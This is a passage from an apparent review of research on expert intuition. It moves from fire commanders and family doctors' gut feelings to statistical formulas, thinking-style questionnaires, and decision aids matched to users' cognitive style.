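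The engineers also switched between intuition and analysis within a single task. Hamm (1985), in *Moment by Moment Variation in the Cognitive Activity of Experts*, analysed recordings of six of them thinking aloud as they wrote their formulas. They switched faster when they worked on capacity than on beauty, and the accuracy of their formulas was related to how they divided their time between different kinds of thinking. With six people this is only weak evidence, but it fits the common experience of looking at a half-finished calculation and feeling that the answer can't be right.

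### How fire commanders decide

The psychologist Gary Klein began by studying experts who had to act within a minute or so. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting crews about emergencies they had recently handled. The commanders had usually considered just one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two because they were short of time.

*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes a commander who arrived at a four-storey block of flats and saw, through a basement window, a fire in the laundry chute. There was no smoke at the front, so he judged that the fire had only just started. He sent crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above, but they reported that it had already got past them. He walked back to the front, saw smoke coming from under the roof and realised that the fire had gone up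 the chute and along the top corridor. He called for a second unit and switched his crews from fighting the fire to searching for residents. Everyone got out, but the building was gutted.

Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. An experienced commander recognises a situation as one of a familiar kind, here a vertical shaft fire that has just begun. This gives him a realistic goal, cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual course of action. If there is time, he tests the action by imagining it carried out in this building. If he foresees a problem, he changes the plan, and if he can't fix the problem, he moves on to the next most usual action. He takes the first workable plan and doesn't look for the best one. He can also check his reading of the situation by comparing what happens with what he expected. When the crews reported fire above the second floor,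 the commander learned that he had misread the situation.

In this model, intuitive pattern recognition produces an option, and the decision maker then deliberately runs through it in their mind. The model resembles the default-interventionist theory, except that Klein expects the first idea to be good because it comes from years of experience.

Klein counted how often people in several occupations decided this way, excluding routine cases. Experienced city fire commanders did so at 80% of 156 decision points, and design engineers, who were under no time pressure, at 60% of 51. Tank platoon leaders in their first days of training did so at 42%. In a study of only the harder decisions, the figures were 58% for expert fire commanders and 46% for novices. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers counted a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had compared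 two options.

These counts of how people decided don't measure how often the decisions were right. They also depend on what people reported afterwards, and Klein concedes that he can't rule out that the commanders compared options without being aware of it. Researchers in his tradition mostly pick experts by their reputation among colleagues. That is reasonable where nobody measures performance, but the firefighters whom colleagues admire may not be better at limiting fire damage.

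One of Klein's own examples shows how the method can go wrong. In 1973 an Israeli general had to decide what to do about a Libyan airliner that had strayed into airspace under Israeli control. He was willing to believe it was lost until it seemed to prepare to land and then turned away to the west. He tried and failed to imagine an honest pilot doing this, so he decided to force the plane down. It was an ordinary passenger flight, and more than a hundred people died. Klein thinks it is hard to name a better way of deciding, even with hindsight. But the general's failure to think of an innocent explanation was weak evidence that there wasn't one, especially as he can't have had much experience of lost airliners. Klein does warn elsewhere in the chapter that people without the necessary experience may not think of a good course of action first, and that recognition can lead to tunnel vision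 and self-deception when the task is to work out what an enemy will do.

### When an expert's hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had formed his view of experts while serving in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could foresee how he would do, but results from the training school showed that the predictions were almost worthless. Even after learning this, he felt just as confident about the next candidate. He called this feeling the "illusion of validity".

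Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, but after several years of discussion they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on what skilled intuition requires. Both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse who sees that a baby is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as a child who sees that an animal is a dog. People can recognise only what they have had a chance to learn, so skilled intuition needs a valid environment, in which cues are reliably linked to outcomes, and enough practice there with quick, clear feedback.

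Fire commanders can learn to anticipate a building's collapse because burning buildings usually give signs first and commanders see many fires. But no amount of practice will teach an investor to pick shares from public information, because the price already reflects anything useful in it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same class. In a long-running study of such forecasts, highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

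An environment can be valid even when its outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but they get better at spotting favourable bets. People can also learn the wrong lesson from their environment. Early in the twentieth century, one physician was known for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting people.

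Experts are usually better at some judgements in their field than at others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors are better at assessing unpaid bills than at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Such gaps are hard for other people to notice, and often for the analyst too, because the analyst knows a lot about the company and has a deserved reputation.

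Kahneman and Klein agreed that confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is sound. People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. If three friends tell Ruth that a city is unfriendly, she will feel surer than if one does, even if all three heard it from the same person. She can't tell from the feeling whether it comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. The experts Klein studied seem to know their limits better than those Kahneman studied, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly when they are wrong. But outsiders can't judge experts by how sure they sound, because people who don't know their limits can sound just as sure.

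This is a problem for aids that ask users how certain they are and use the answer to judge when they need help. It would be better to ask whether the user has made this kind of judgement many times, and whether they soon found out each time if they were right. For Ruth's move, the answer to both questions is no.

Kahneman and Klein both liked Klein's "premortem", a check that draws on people's expertise without trusting their confidence. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that it has failed disastrously, each spend two minutes writing down why, and then read out their reasons, starting with the leader. People find more faults in a plan when they assume it has failed, and the exercise allows those with doubts to voice them.

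### Doctors who feel that something is wrong

Family doctors see many feverish children, nearly all of whom get better by themselves. A few have meningitis, sepsis or pneumonia, and early on they can look much like the rest. In a 2012 *BMJ* study, Ann Van den Bruel and her colleagues followed 3,890 children who saw doctors in Flanders about a recent illness. At the first visit, the doctors recorded the child's symptoms, their clinical assessment and any gut feeling, defined as an intuitive sense that something was wrong even if they weren't sure why. The researchers then used hospital records to identify the children who had a serious infection.

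The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be severely ill. Six of these (0.2%) later went into hospital with a serious infection. According to the medical magazine Pulse, the doctors were more than 25 times as likely to have noted a gut feeling about one of these six as about one of the other children. Acting on those gut feelings would have caught two of the six cases but also raised 44 false alarms.

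The "25 times" figure is the ratio of two percentages. Doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six children with a missed infection (33%) and about 44 of the other 3,363 (1.3%). For a doctor who has the feeling, the chance that the child is seriously ill is more useful. That chance is two in 46, or about 4%, compared with one in 560 for all children in this group. The increase is plenty of reason to examine the child again or ring the parents that evening, though the doctor will still be wrong 22 times out of 23.

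All this depends on two of the six children with missed infections. If the doctors had felt uneasy about only one of them, the ratio would have been about half as large. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, notes that only 21 children in the whole study went into hospital, and suggests that the absence of a gut feeling might be the more useful sign. But among the children who seemed well, the absence of a gut feeling did little to rule out serious illness. Doctors had no gut feeling about four of the six missed infections, so its absence lowered the chance of serious illness only from one in 560 to about one in 830.

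*A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family* factors that affect when seriously ill children reach hospital lists several triggers for the doctors' feeling, including a history of convulsions, drowsiness, the child's breathing and, above all, worried parents. A mother who insists that this illness is different has seen her child ill many times, so the feeling may come as much from her intuition as from the doctor's own. The review also found that doctors didn't always act on the feeling.

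Later studies found gut feeling less predictive. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covered 8,394 children with coughs and chest infections, seen by 518 clinicians in England. Children were more likely to be given antibiotics or referred to hospital if the clinician had a gut feeling that something was wrong. But after the researchers adjusted for recorded symptoms and signs, the feeling didn't predict whether a child would come back. It may only have summed up what the doctor had already written down. Or it may have been accurate, but didn't predict which children came back because doctors treated the ones they were worried about and the treatment worked.

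Another study, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, found that a gut feeling that a feverish child was seriously ill had limited value, especially when it came from doctors in training rather than senior doctors. A sense of reassurance, the impression that the illness would pass, did predict that a child had no serious bacterial infection. We would expect this from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because doctors see thousands of mild illnesses and can learn very well what one looks like, but have far fewer chances to learn what early meningitis looks like. Van den Bruel told the University of Oxford that vaccination has made serious infections even rarer. At the rate found in Flanders, 21 in 3,890, a doctor who saw ten newly ill children a week would see one serious infection about every four months.

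### Simple formulas against experienced professionals

The strongest evidence against expert intuition began with a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl. It covered about 20 studies that compared clinicians, mostly psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as how well students would do or whether offenders would be convicted again. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

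Grove and four colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas did better than clinicians in 63 studies, about as well in 65 and worse in eight. The formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting college grades, throat infections, suicide attempts and how long people would stay in a job.

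Hammond's complaint that intuition can at best match the formula doesn't apply here. A patient either has the throat infection or doesn't, whatever the formula predicts, so clinicians could have been more accurate than the formulas, and in eight studies they were. The formulas were often wrong too, but less often than the clinicians overall.

One reason is that professionals are inconsistent, and may give different answers about the same case on different days. Inconsistency reduces their accuracy so much that even a model built from an expert's own past judgements usually predicts better than the expert does. It is also why the highway engineers judged beauty best by formula. Their formulas contained only what they already knew, but treated all 40 roads the same way. The other reason is that statistics can detect weak cues that a busy person would never notice. Both advantages matter most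 where cues are weak, as they were for most of the outcomes in Grove's review. Kahneman and Klein don't take the results as proof that clinicians are inept. Where a cue is strong and simple, people find it too, given enough practice and quick feedback.

Formulas also do better than people at the other extreme, when the task is so predictable that people fail only because their attention lapses. Driverless airport trains are an example.

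Researchers can't build this kind of formula for a firefighter's decisions, because it requires a trustworthy list of cues, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and some assurance that conditions won't change. No one has thousands of records of laundry-chute fires with the commander's orders and the resulting damage. The research on formulas hardly conflicts with the research on fire commanders, because they cover different work, and Klein never tested his commanders against a formula or against outcomes.

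The formulas in Meehl's and Grove's reviews are also very different from deliberation, because researchers built and checked them and clinicians didn't have to work them out on the spot. When the highway engineers wrote their own formulas without data to fit them to, 24 of the formulas contained slips, and about half of the engineers would have done better on safety and capacity by looking at film or a bar graph. So the reviews support giving professionals a tested formula, but they give little reason to tell professionals to think harder.

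Experts can also supply the observations that only a person can make, and a formula can combine them the same way each time. In the engineers' beauty formulas, citizens rated the scenery and an equation added up the ratings. A gut feeling about a sick child could likewise be recorded at the first visit, with the temperature and breathing rate, and entered into a formula. Researchers would need a study with far more than 21 seriously ill children to find out how much weight to give it.

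## Questionnaires on thinking style and what they predict

Fire commanders and family doctors rely on intuition largely because of the work they do. Away from work, one commander may buy a car on a feeling while another reads reviews for a month. Psychologists call this personal leaning a thinking style, and they have tried to measure it and link it to the quality of people's decisions. Fitting a decision aid to its users' thinking styles is pointless unless those styles can be measured and affect how well people decide.

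### Four ways to measure style

Most researchers measure thinking style by asking people to describe themselves. In Epstein's Rational-Experiential Inventory, people rate how true statements about reasoning and about hunches are of them, which produces two separate scores. The need for cognition scale measures how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The General Decision-Making Style inventory distinguishes five habits: rational, intuitive, dependent (on other people's advice), avoidant and spontaneous.

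The Cognitive Reflection Test measures performance rather than preference, because it consists of three problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, someone who loves thinking hard may still give the wrong answer, ten cents, to the bat-and-ball puzzle.

The sample items below come from PsyToolkit, a library of psychological tests; the *Need for Cognition* and *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)* pages of a guide by UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school; and *Cognitive reflection predicts real-life decision outcomes* (Juanchich, Dewberry and colleagues, 2015).

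| Instrument | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Rational-Experiential Inventory, rational scale | "I have a logical mind" |
| Rational-Experiential Inventory, experiential scale | "I believe in trusting my hunches" |
| Need for cognition | "I prefer complex to simple problems" |
| General Decision-Making Style, intuitive scale | "When I make decisions, I tend to rely on my intuition" |
| General Decision-Making Style, spontaneous scale | "I generally make snap decisions" |
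| Cognitive Reflection Test | Lily pads double in area every day and fill a lake in 48 days. When did they fill half of it? (Day 47, though many people think of 24.) |

Researchers define thinking style as distinct from ability, but their questionnaires don't always separate the two. In Epstein's inventory, "I enjoy thinking in abstract terms" is about preference, while "I am much better at figuring things out logically than most people" is about ability. The Cognitive Reflection Test is partly a test of arithmetic, since people who are good with numbers tend to do well on it. But it also predicts performance on some tasks that involve no calculation.

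Trusting a hunch is also different from deciding in a hurry. Juanchich and colleagues gave 384 British adults a questionnaire with separate intuitive and spontaneous scales. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the other (a correlation of 0.38). But spontaneous people were less likely to agree that they like to consider all the alternatives (a correlation of −0.38), while scores on the intuitive scale were almost unrelated to agreement (0.01). Ruth, who has spent days on her table and still feels that she should refuse the job, may be intuitive without being spontaneous.

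### Strong on both, or on neither

*Meta-analytic Investigations of the Relation Between Intuition and Analysis* (Wang, Highhouse and colleagues, 2015) combined 80 studies with 27,501 people and found that a preference for intuition and a preference for analysis were uncorrelated. This doesn't fit the common picture of a line with intuitive types at one end and analytical types at the other. Hammond's continuum is compatible with the finding because it describes how someone thinks about one task at one time, and the same person can often be at either end.

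If scores for intuitive and analytical thinking are unrelated, about a quarter of people are above average on both and another quarter are below average on both. A decision aid that began with the question "Are you intuitive or analytical?" would have no suitable category for about half its users.

Reliance on intuition and reliance on deliberation may not be fully independent. Pachur and Spaar (2015), in *Domain-specific preferences for intuition and deliberation in decision making*, asked 149 Swiss students about their decisions in general and about six kinds of decision. In three of the six, students who relied more on intuition tended to rely somewhat less on deliberation, with correlations between −0.18 and −0.30. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and *Short-Scale Construction Using Meta-Analytic Ant Colony Optimization* found signs of this habit in answers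 to the need for cognition scale. Such people may score high on both intuition and analysis, which could hide a modest trade-off between them.

### How much style predicts

*Thinking Styles and Decision Making* (Phillips, Fletcher and colleagues, 2016) combined 89 samples, totaling 17,704 people, to test whether thinking style is associated with better decisions. A decision counted as good if it was correct by the accepted standard for the task. More reflective people made slightly better decisions (correlation 0.11), and more intuitive people made slightly worse ones (−0.09). Both styles were associated with a slightly better experience of deciding, which included enjoyment and speed.

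Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that goes along with differences in style. The square of 0.11 is about 0.012, or roughly 1%. Another way to understand the figure is to count people. If both scores follow a bell curve, the probability that someone with an above-average style score also performs above average is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. With no correlation, P is 50%. With r = 0.11 it is 53.5%, so among 100 people who are more reflective than average, 53 or 54 perform better than average.

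A reflective thinking style seems to matter more at work than an intuitive one. *The relations of reflective and intuitive thinking styles with task performance* (Alaybek, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combined 71 samples with 11,713 people and found that reflective style correlated at 0.213 with job performance. The correlation for intuitive style was tiny, at 0.051.

| Style and setting | Correlation with performance | Share of differences in performance | Above-average performers per 100 people with above-average style scores |
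|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective, decision tasks | 0.11 | 1.2% | 53 or 54 |
| Intuitive, decision tasks | −0.09 | 0.8% | 47 |
| Reflective, at work | 0.213 | 4.5% | 57 |
| Intuitive, at work | 0.051 | 0.3% | 52 |

The two pairs of figures aren't strictly comparable. Researchers usually adjust estimates like the workplace correlations upwards to allow for imprecise measurement, and this may explain some of the gap. Even at work, however, a designer who knew only that a user was reflective would know little about how well that user decides.

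The correlations behind these averages vary by task and job. Phillips and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.29 when the task suited the style, and up to 0.35 on particular tasks. Time pressure weakened the link between reflection and performance in their data, but in Alaybek's workplace analysis the link was stronger in jobs with more time pressure. Perhaps a deadline of a few seconds prevents reflection, while a busy job still leaves a reflective person hours to plan. The workplace link was also stronger in complex jobs and in jobs that call for creativity. The small positive link between intuition and performance was stronger in complex jobs too.

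The larger correlations on suitable tasks do not directly test the matching claim, because they come from comparing different people rather than the same person using two aids.

### Style, intelligence and everyday life

Reflective people also tend to be somewhat more intelligent. Alaybek, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analytic relations between thinking styles and intelligence*, combined 58 samples totalling 15,569 adults and found a correlation of 0.274 between reflective style and intelligence. For intuitive style the correlation was −0.095, which chance could explain.

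Intelligence alone could therefore explain why reflective people do slightly better in decision tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence correlates at 0.4 with performance on some set of problems and that style has no effect of its own. Reflective style would still correlate with performance at about 0.274 × 0.4, or 0.11, which is the figure Phillips and colleagues reported. Style may also have an effect of its own, but a study has to measure intelligence as well to find out.

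In the workplace analysis, reflective style still predicted performance after Alaybek and colleagues had controlled for intelligence and conscientiousness. A master's thesis, *Predicting Job Performance* (Earll, 2026), reports the same for the Cognitive Reflection Test, using supervisors' ratings of employees. Those ratings are subjective, though, and supervisors may think better of people who visibly deliberate.

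Juanchich and colleagues looked at people's lives outside work. Their 384 participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test and reported which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced in the past ten years. For example, 12% had missed a flight, 33% had ruined clothes by ignoring the washing instructions and 40% had got blisters from sunburn. Rarer outcomes counted for more, as a rough adjustment for severity, and people who had never taken a flight weren't given credit for not missing one.

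People who did better on the test had avoided slightly more of these outcomes. The correlation was 0.14, which accounts for 2% of the differences between people. Earlier research had found correlations of 0.30 to 0.42 between the test and laboratory decision problems. When Juanchich and colleagues allowed for personality and decision-making styles, the test's link to these outcomes was no longer statistically reliable. Their 16 measures together accounted for only 11% of the differences. Conscientious people had better outcomes and extraverts had worse ones. Age, which wasn't among the 16, had a correlation of 0.30 with good outcomes, higher than any trait or style.

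Juanchich and colleagues acknowledge that a list of bad outcomes is an incomplete measure of good decisions. If Ruth turns down the job and spends ten dull years where she is, she may still avoid every outcome on the list.

Styles other than intuition may matter more in everyday life. *Incremental Validity of Decision-Making Styles in Predicting Real-Life and Work-Related Outcomes* describes three further studies of students, employees and entrepreneurs. Among the students, decision-making styles predicted important real-life and academic outcomes, with the avoidant and spontaneous styles predicting them best, while cognitive ability did not. Among employees, the effects of style shrank after controlling for personality but didn't disappear. If putting decisions off and rushing them do more harm than trusting a hunch, an aid could help by reminding people of a deadline or prompting them to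 wait a day.

### When people have to think against their style

In *Determinants of judgment and decision making quality*, Ayal, Rusou and colleagues (2015) tested more directly whether people do better when they think in their preferred way, which correlations can't show. They gave 81 Israeli students Epstein's inventory, then told half of them that, according to research, intuition produces the best decisions, and the other half that logic and analytical thought do. All the students then answered six questions with a tempting biased answer. One was a version of the marble problem, in which people prefer nine chances in 100 to one chance in ten.

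| Average share of biased answers | Told to think analytically | Told to use intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Less analytical students | 51% | 64% |
| More analytical students | 43% | 51% |

The less analytical students gave more biased answers when told to use intuition, although they should have given fewer if people did best in their own style. The analytical instruction helped them at least as much as it helped the others, and the benefit didn't differ reliably between the two groups.

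The experiment had about 20 students in each cell of the table, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. The six questions hardly measured a common skill, since students who avoided one bias often fell for another. Every group received instructions, so it is unclear whether the advice to analyse helped or the advice to use intuition did harm. The questions also had definite answers that suit analysis, so the results can't show what would happen in a task that suits intuition.

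The second experiment included such a task. Ayal and colleagues gave 40 students either eight multiplications, such as a two-digit number times a one-digit number, or photographs of eight faces. The students saw all 28 possible pairs and chose the larger product or the nicer face in each. The researchers counted how often a student's choices went in a circle, as when someone prefers face A to B, B to C, and C to A. A student who chose at random would produce about 14 circles.

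With multiplications, students told to think analytically produced 4.7 circles on average and those told to use intuition produced 8.2. With faces the order reversed, to 2.5 circles for the analytical group and 0.4 for the intuitive group. This agrees with Hammond's view that thinking should fit the task. But each group had only about ten students, and the analytical groups also had to type their reasons for every item, which may have distracted them. Counting circles measures coherence, so the face results show that the intuitive students were consistent, but the faces task had no right answer. Ayal and colleagues didn't measure the students' thinking styles in this experiment, so it gives no evidence about whether thinking should fit the person.

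"Decisional fit" occurs when people decide in the way they prefer. *Individual strategy preferences and decisional fit* (Betsch and Kunz, 2008) reports five studies of it. In three of them, people with a strong preference for one strategy placed a higher value on what they had chosen or evaluated if they had used that strategy. In the other two, people felt less regret after decisional fit.

Dijkstra, van der Pligt and van Kleef (2017), in *Fit between decision mode and processing style predicts subjective value*, found something similar with coffee thermoses. They had 110 people match shapes, such as a large square made of small triangles, to find out whether each person attended more to the whole or to the details. They then asked the participants to choose a thermos they might win, either by their first feeling or after weighing pros and cons. Among those who deliberated, people who focused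 on details put a higher price on the thermos they had picked. Among those who went by feeling, the focus made no difference. The instructions didn't reliably change which thermos people chose.

These experiments measured how people felt about their choices, and a person can feel good about a bad choice. If a fitted aid had the same effect, its users would report more satisfaction and less regret even if they chose no better. Less regret would still benefit Ruth, since much of her decision has no right answer. But she might feel less regret whichever job she chose, so this wouldn't help her choose between them.

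### How far the scores can be trusted

People may not know how they decide. In Juanchich's study, those who said they like to consider all the alternatives did no better on the Cognitive Reflection Test than anyone else (a correlation of 0.03), although one might expect them to check their first answers. Those who called themselves intuitive did slightly worse (−0.15). Self-descriptions can still be useful. Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022), in *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, combined 145 samples and found that more reflective people were less likely to believe conspiracy theories. The link was about as strong whether researchers measured reflection with questionnaires or performance tests.

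Most of the decision tasks also favour people who like working through rules, because the right answer comes from applying a rule. Ayal and colleagues accept that such tasks can't represent all the decisions people face, and recommend including intuitive tasks in tests of decision making. Until researchers do that, they can infer little about people who decide well in familiar settings from the small negative correlation for intuition in Phillips's data.

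Finally, a style may not be a lasting trait, although people answer the same general questions fairly consistently. *The REIm-13* reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.74 between two rounds of a short successor to Epstein's inventory among Australian adults, and a study of British business students found the General Decision-Making Style inventory similarly consistent over time. But at a correlation of 0.7, an aid that sorted its users into those above and below the average score would put about a quarter of them in the other group if they took the questionnaire again.

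A person's thinking style also differs by the kind of decision. The students in Pachur and Spaar's study relied more on intuition when choosing partners, clothes and restaurants, and more on deliberation when choosing doctors and electronic devices. Their reliance on intuition in choosing a partner was unrelated to their reliance on it in choosing a phone (correlation 0.01). Answers varied at least as much between the six kinds of decision for the same student as between students for the same kind of decision.

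The students relied more on intuition where they thought they usually made good decisions, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.44. That would be sensible if they were right about their skill, since intuition depends on experience. But part of the link comes from the questionnaire's wording, because one intuition item mentions having enough experience to know what to do, and another mentions gut feelings that usually work well. Pachur and Spaar didn't check whether the students' decisions were good.

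*Cognitive Style as Environmentally Sensitive Individual Differences in Cognition* treats styles as ways of adapting that develop from inborn tendencies and change with the demands of a person's surroundings. On that view, a change of job or city could change someone's style. A designer who still wants to ask Ruth about her style would do better to ask how she makes decisions like this one. She may trust her feelings about restaurants, because she has eaten in hundreds, but want a table of figures before she moves to another city.

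## Tests of decision aids fitted to the user's thinking style

Knowing that a user likes to decide by feel helps a designer only if an aid made for such people improves the user's decisions. The matching claim is that people decide better with aids that fit their thinking style. Researchers have tested versions of this claim since the 1970s, mostly on managers using company information systems, but many of their experiments could not have confirmed it, whatever the results.

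### The pattern that would support fitting

Suppose a company has equal numbers of intuitive and analytical managers, who choose suppliers using either a chart or a table of figures. A year later the company scores their choices out of 100. The invented scores below show two possible results.

| | Crossover: chart | Crossover: table | One best aid: chart | One best aid: table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
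| Intuitive managers | 70 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Analytical managers | 62 | 74 | 58 | 74 |

In the first two columns, each group does best with a different aid, which researchers call a crossover. If the company gives every manager the aid that suits them, the average score is 72, five points higher than if it gives everyone the table, the better single aid (67).

In the last two columns, the table is the best aid for both groups, and giving the intuitive managers the chart would lower the average from 67 to 64.5. A researcher with these scores could still truthfully report that analytical managers decide better, and that the table helps them much more than it helps intuitive managers (16 points against five). Both findings sound like support for fitting aids to styles, but the company has no reason to offer a second aid when the same one is best for both groups.

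Even a real crossover may help little in practice, because style questionnaires are imprecise. If the questionnaire put one manager in five in the wrong group, the average with fitted aids would fall from 72 to 69.8, erasing nearly half the gain.

To detect a crossover, researchers need people of both styles, at least two aids, and a measure of decision quality. They also need many participants, because with four equal groups, the estimate of how much more the table helps people of one style than the other is twice as uncertain as the estimate of its average benefit.

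### From psychological types to report formats

The idea of fitting information systems to managers' minds took hold in 1973, when Mason and Mitroff published *A Program for Research on Management Information Systems*. They defined an information system as a person of a certain psychological type who faces a problem in an organisation and needs evidence, presented in some form, to solve it. They argued that most designers had assumed only one type of person and one form of presentation. Burton Swanson (1984), in *Comments on “The Invasion of the Mind” by I.I. Mitroff*, recalls that they suspected designers tend to trust facts and logic and wrongly assume that managers do too. Later work proposed an information system that told stories, to appeal to managers' feelings.

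When companies changed a management information system, they usually relied on observation and interviews. *Cognitive and Personality Tests for the Design of Management Information Systems* (1977) proposed also testing users' cognitive style, resistance to change and tolerance of stress. By 1979, according to the review *Individual Differences and MIS Success*, researchers had studied differences between users far more than any other factor that might make these systems succeed.

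*The Effect of Cognitive Style and Report Format on Task Performance*, from the same year, describes an experiment that came close to the right design. Its 403 participants took the Embedded Figures Test, in which people search for a simple shape hidden in a complicated pattern, and the researchers classed them as high or low analytic by their scores. The participants then saw five reports made from the same data: raw figures, percentages, a histogram and two graphs of running totals. They ranked the reports by how hard they expected each to be, and then each person answered 20 questions using one of them.

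The high-analytic group did better with every report. Both groups expected the table of raw figures to be the easiest to use and the graph of cumulative percentages the hardest. Both did worse with the reports they expected to be harder, so the table was best for both groups. The researchers suggested giving tasks like this to highly analytic people and choosing whichever report looks simplest to its users. A company can follow the second suggestion without testing anyone's thinking style.

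However, the participants worked on only one task, and a graph might have done better if the questions had been about overall trends. The hidden-shape test also measures ability at least as much as preference, so the high-analytic group's lead may reflect only greater ability.

### Effects of style that fall short of a crossover

Some later researchers did find that style made a difference. Green and Hughes (1986), in *Effects of Decision Support Systems Training and Cognitive Style*, trained 63 managers to use a decision support system and found that the effect of training type on their first use of the system depended on their cognitive style. This could happen in either half of the invented table. The study measured how the managers made decisions, not how well the decisions turned out. Even with only two types of training and two styles, each combination would have about 16 managers.

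*Decision support systems (DSS) design for operations managers* (1987) came closer to the matching claim. It took the view that production managers receive reports suited to their style only by chance, and it studied how report design and style together affected scheduling decisions. It concluded that managers with certain styles decided more effectively with particular reports. That result could arise from a crossover, in which managers with different styles do best with different reports. It could also arise if one report helped managers of one style and made no difference to the rest, in which case everyone could be given that report.

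Fox and Spence, in *The Effect of Decision Style* (2005), compared managers who have to use an unsuitable program to right-handed people cutting with left-handed scissors. They gave 52 project managers from eight organisations a questionnaire, which showed that half preferred a structured approach to decisions and half a looser one. The managers then used Microsoft Project, a scheduling program, to plan the same imaginary project. The structured managers took about 13 and a half minutes on average and made 1.1 errors or omissions, while the others took about 20 minutes and made 3.4. In three further tasks, the managers used the program to answer questions about changes to the project, and the differences could have been due to chance. On the last of these tasks, about an earlier deadline, the managers with the most people-oriented style scored highest.

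The experiment shows fairly convincingly that structured people are quicker at making plans in Microsoft Project. It can't show that the program was a poor fit for the others' thinking style, because Fox and Spence gave everyone the same program, and the slower managers might have been slower with any program. To find out, Fox and Spence would have needed to test whether those managers did better with a second program designed for people who dislike structure.

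### Huber's call for a halt, and Robey's reply

The best-known criticism of fitting decision aids to users' cognitive style is George Huber's 1983 article *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs*. It was prompted by job applications he read while recruiting information systems staff for the University of Wisconsin, more than half of which listed the use of cognitive style in design as a main interest. In *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers* (2007), Huber recalls doubting that the idea deserved the research effort and journal space it was getting, and the 1983 article set out his reasons.

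Taylor and Benbasat (1980), in *A Critique of Cognitive Styles Theory and Research*, accepted that styles influence how people use information, but complained that researchers had no adequate theory of what a style was, used many tests that nobody had properly validated, and designed their studies badly. The number of tests alone is a serious obstacle for designers. If one researcher sorts managers by how well they find hidden shapes and another by whether they say they trust hunches, "analytical" means something different in each study, and a designer can't combine the results into a rule.

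Better tests might solve that problem, but Huber didn't expect further research to produce usable guidelines either. Fox and Spence describe another disagreement in the debate, which better measurement alone can't settle. One side held that a system should support a manager's preferred style, and the other that it should supply the style the manager lacks.

Huber told managers to keep a "healthy skepticism" towards anyone who proposed to design a system from paper-and-pencil tests of thinking style. According to Fox and Spence, he conceded that managers might do worse if their company forced them to use a system that supported only a style contrary to their own, and that style deserved some thought when a system offered a choice of features. But offering a choice makes testing less necessary, because managers who can pick a chart or a table show which they prefer.

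Huber asked in his article whether further work on thinking style was a wise use of resources for people interested in system design, and he says in his recollections that he was calling for a halt. Fox and Spence read the article too gently, as advice on how to study style more rigorously and hardly as an indictment of the idea.

Robey replied in the same journal with *Cognitive Style and DSS Design*. He agreed that research on style had not produced a satisfactory basis for design guidelines and would not do so, but he thought awareness of style could be valuable while a system was being developed. For example, an analyst who loves tables may be building a sales system for a director who thinks in terms of particular customers. If she knows that people differ in this way, she may show him a rough version before she builds the whole system. She can do this without a questionnaire or a crossover,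 as long as she doubts that everyone thinks as she does, which is what Mason and Mitroff had originally wanted from designers.

Fox and Spence add that Robey expected research on style to help designers build flexible systems that could support every style, and that he thought a system suited to a manager's preferences might make the job more satisfying. Robey and Huber both stood by their positions in 1992.

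The article led to sessions at three national meetings. Huber later learned that an editor and a reviewer who had recommended publishing it had both done work that it criticised. He says that hardly any research followed, though he says there may have been other causes. This is slightly overstated, since the experiments on the 63 managers and on production managers both came out after his article. But *On human cognition and the design of information systems* (Spence and Tsai, 1997) still described almost two decades of findings on style as inconclusive.

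### Whether people use an aid, and whether they like it

Alavi and Joachimsthaler (1992), in *Revisiting DSS Implementation Research*, combined 144 findings from 33 studies of how organisations introduced decision support systems. Users' involvement, training and experience mattered more to success than psychological factors did, and could improve it by up to 30%. A company that can afford only one of training and style tests should probably choose training. Involvement also achieves part of what Robey wanted, because managers who help to develop a system can object when it doesn't suit them.

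This is weaker evidence against the matching claim itself, because Alavi and Joachimsthaler studied how successfully organisations introduced the systems, not whether people decided better with them. Style can also have little effect on average and still determine which aid is best for whom. In a perfectly balanced crossover, intuitive and analytical people would have the same average score across the two aids, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that style didn't matter.

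Other researchers asked users what they thought of their systems. The preliminary research behind *The cognitive styles of satisfied decision support systems users* (1999) found that satisfaction differed by up to 17% between people with different styles. *The effects of cognitive style and model type* (2001) surveyed 108 final-year information systems students about three computer models for choosing between options. The researchers suspected that intuitive people and those who go by feelings would reject even a very precise model.

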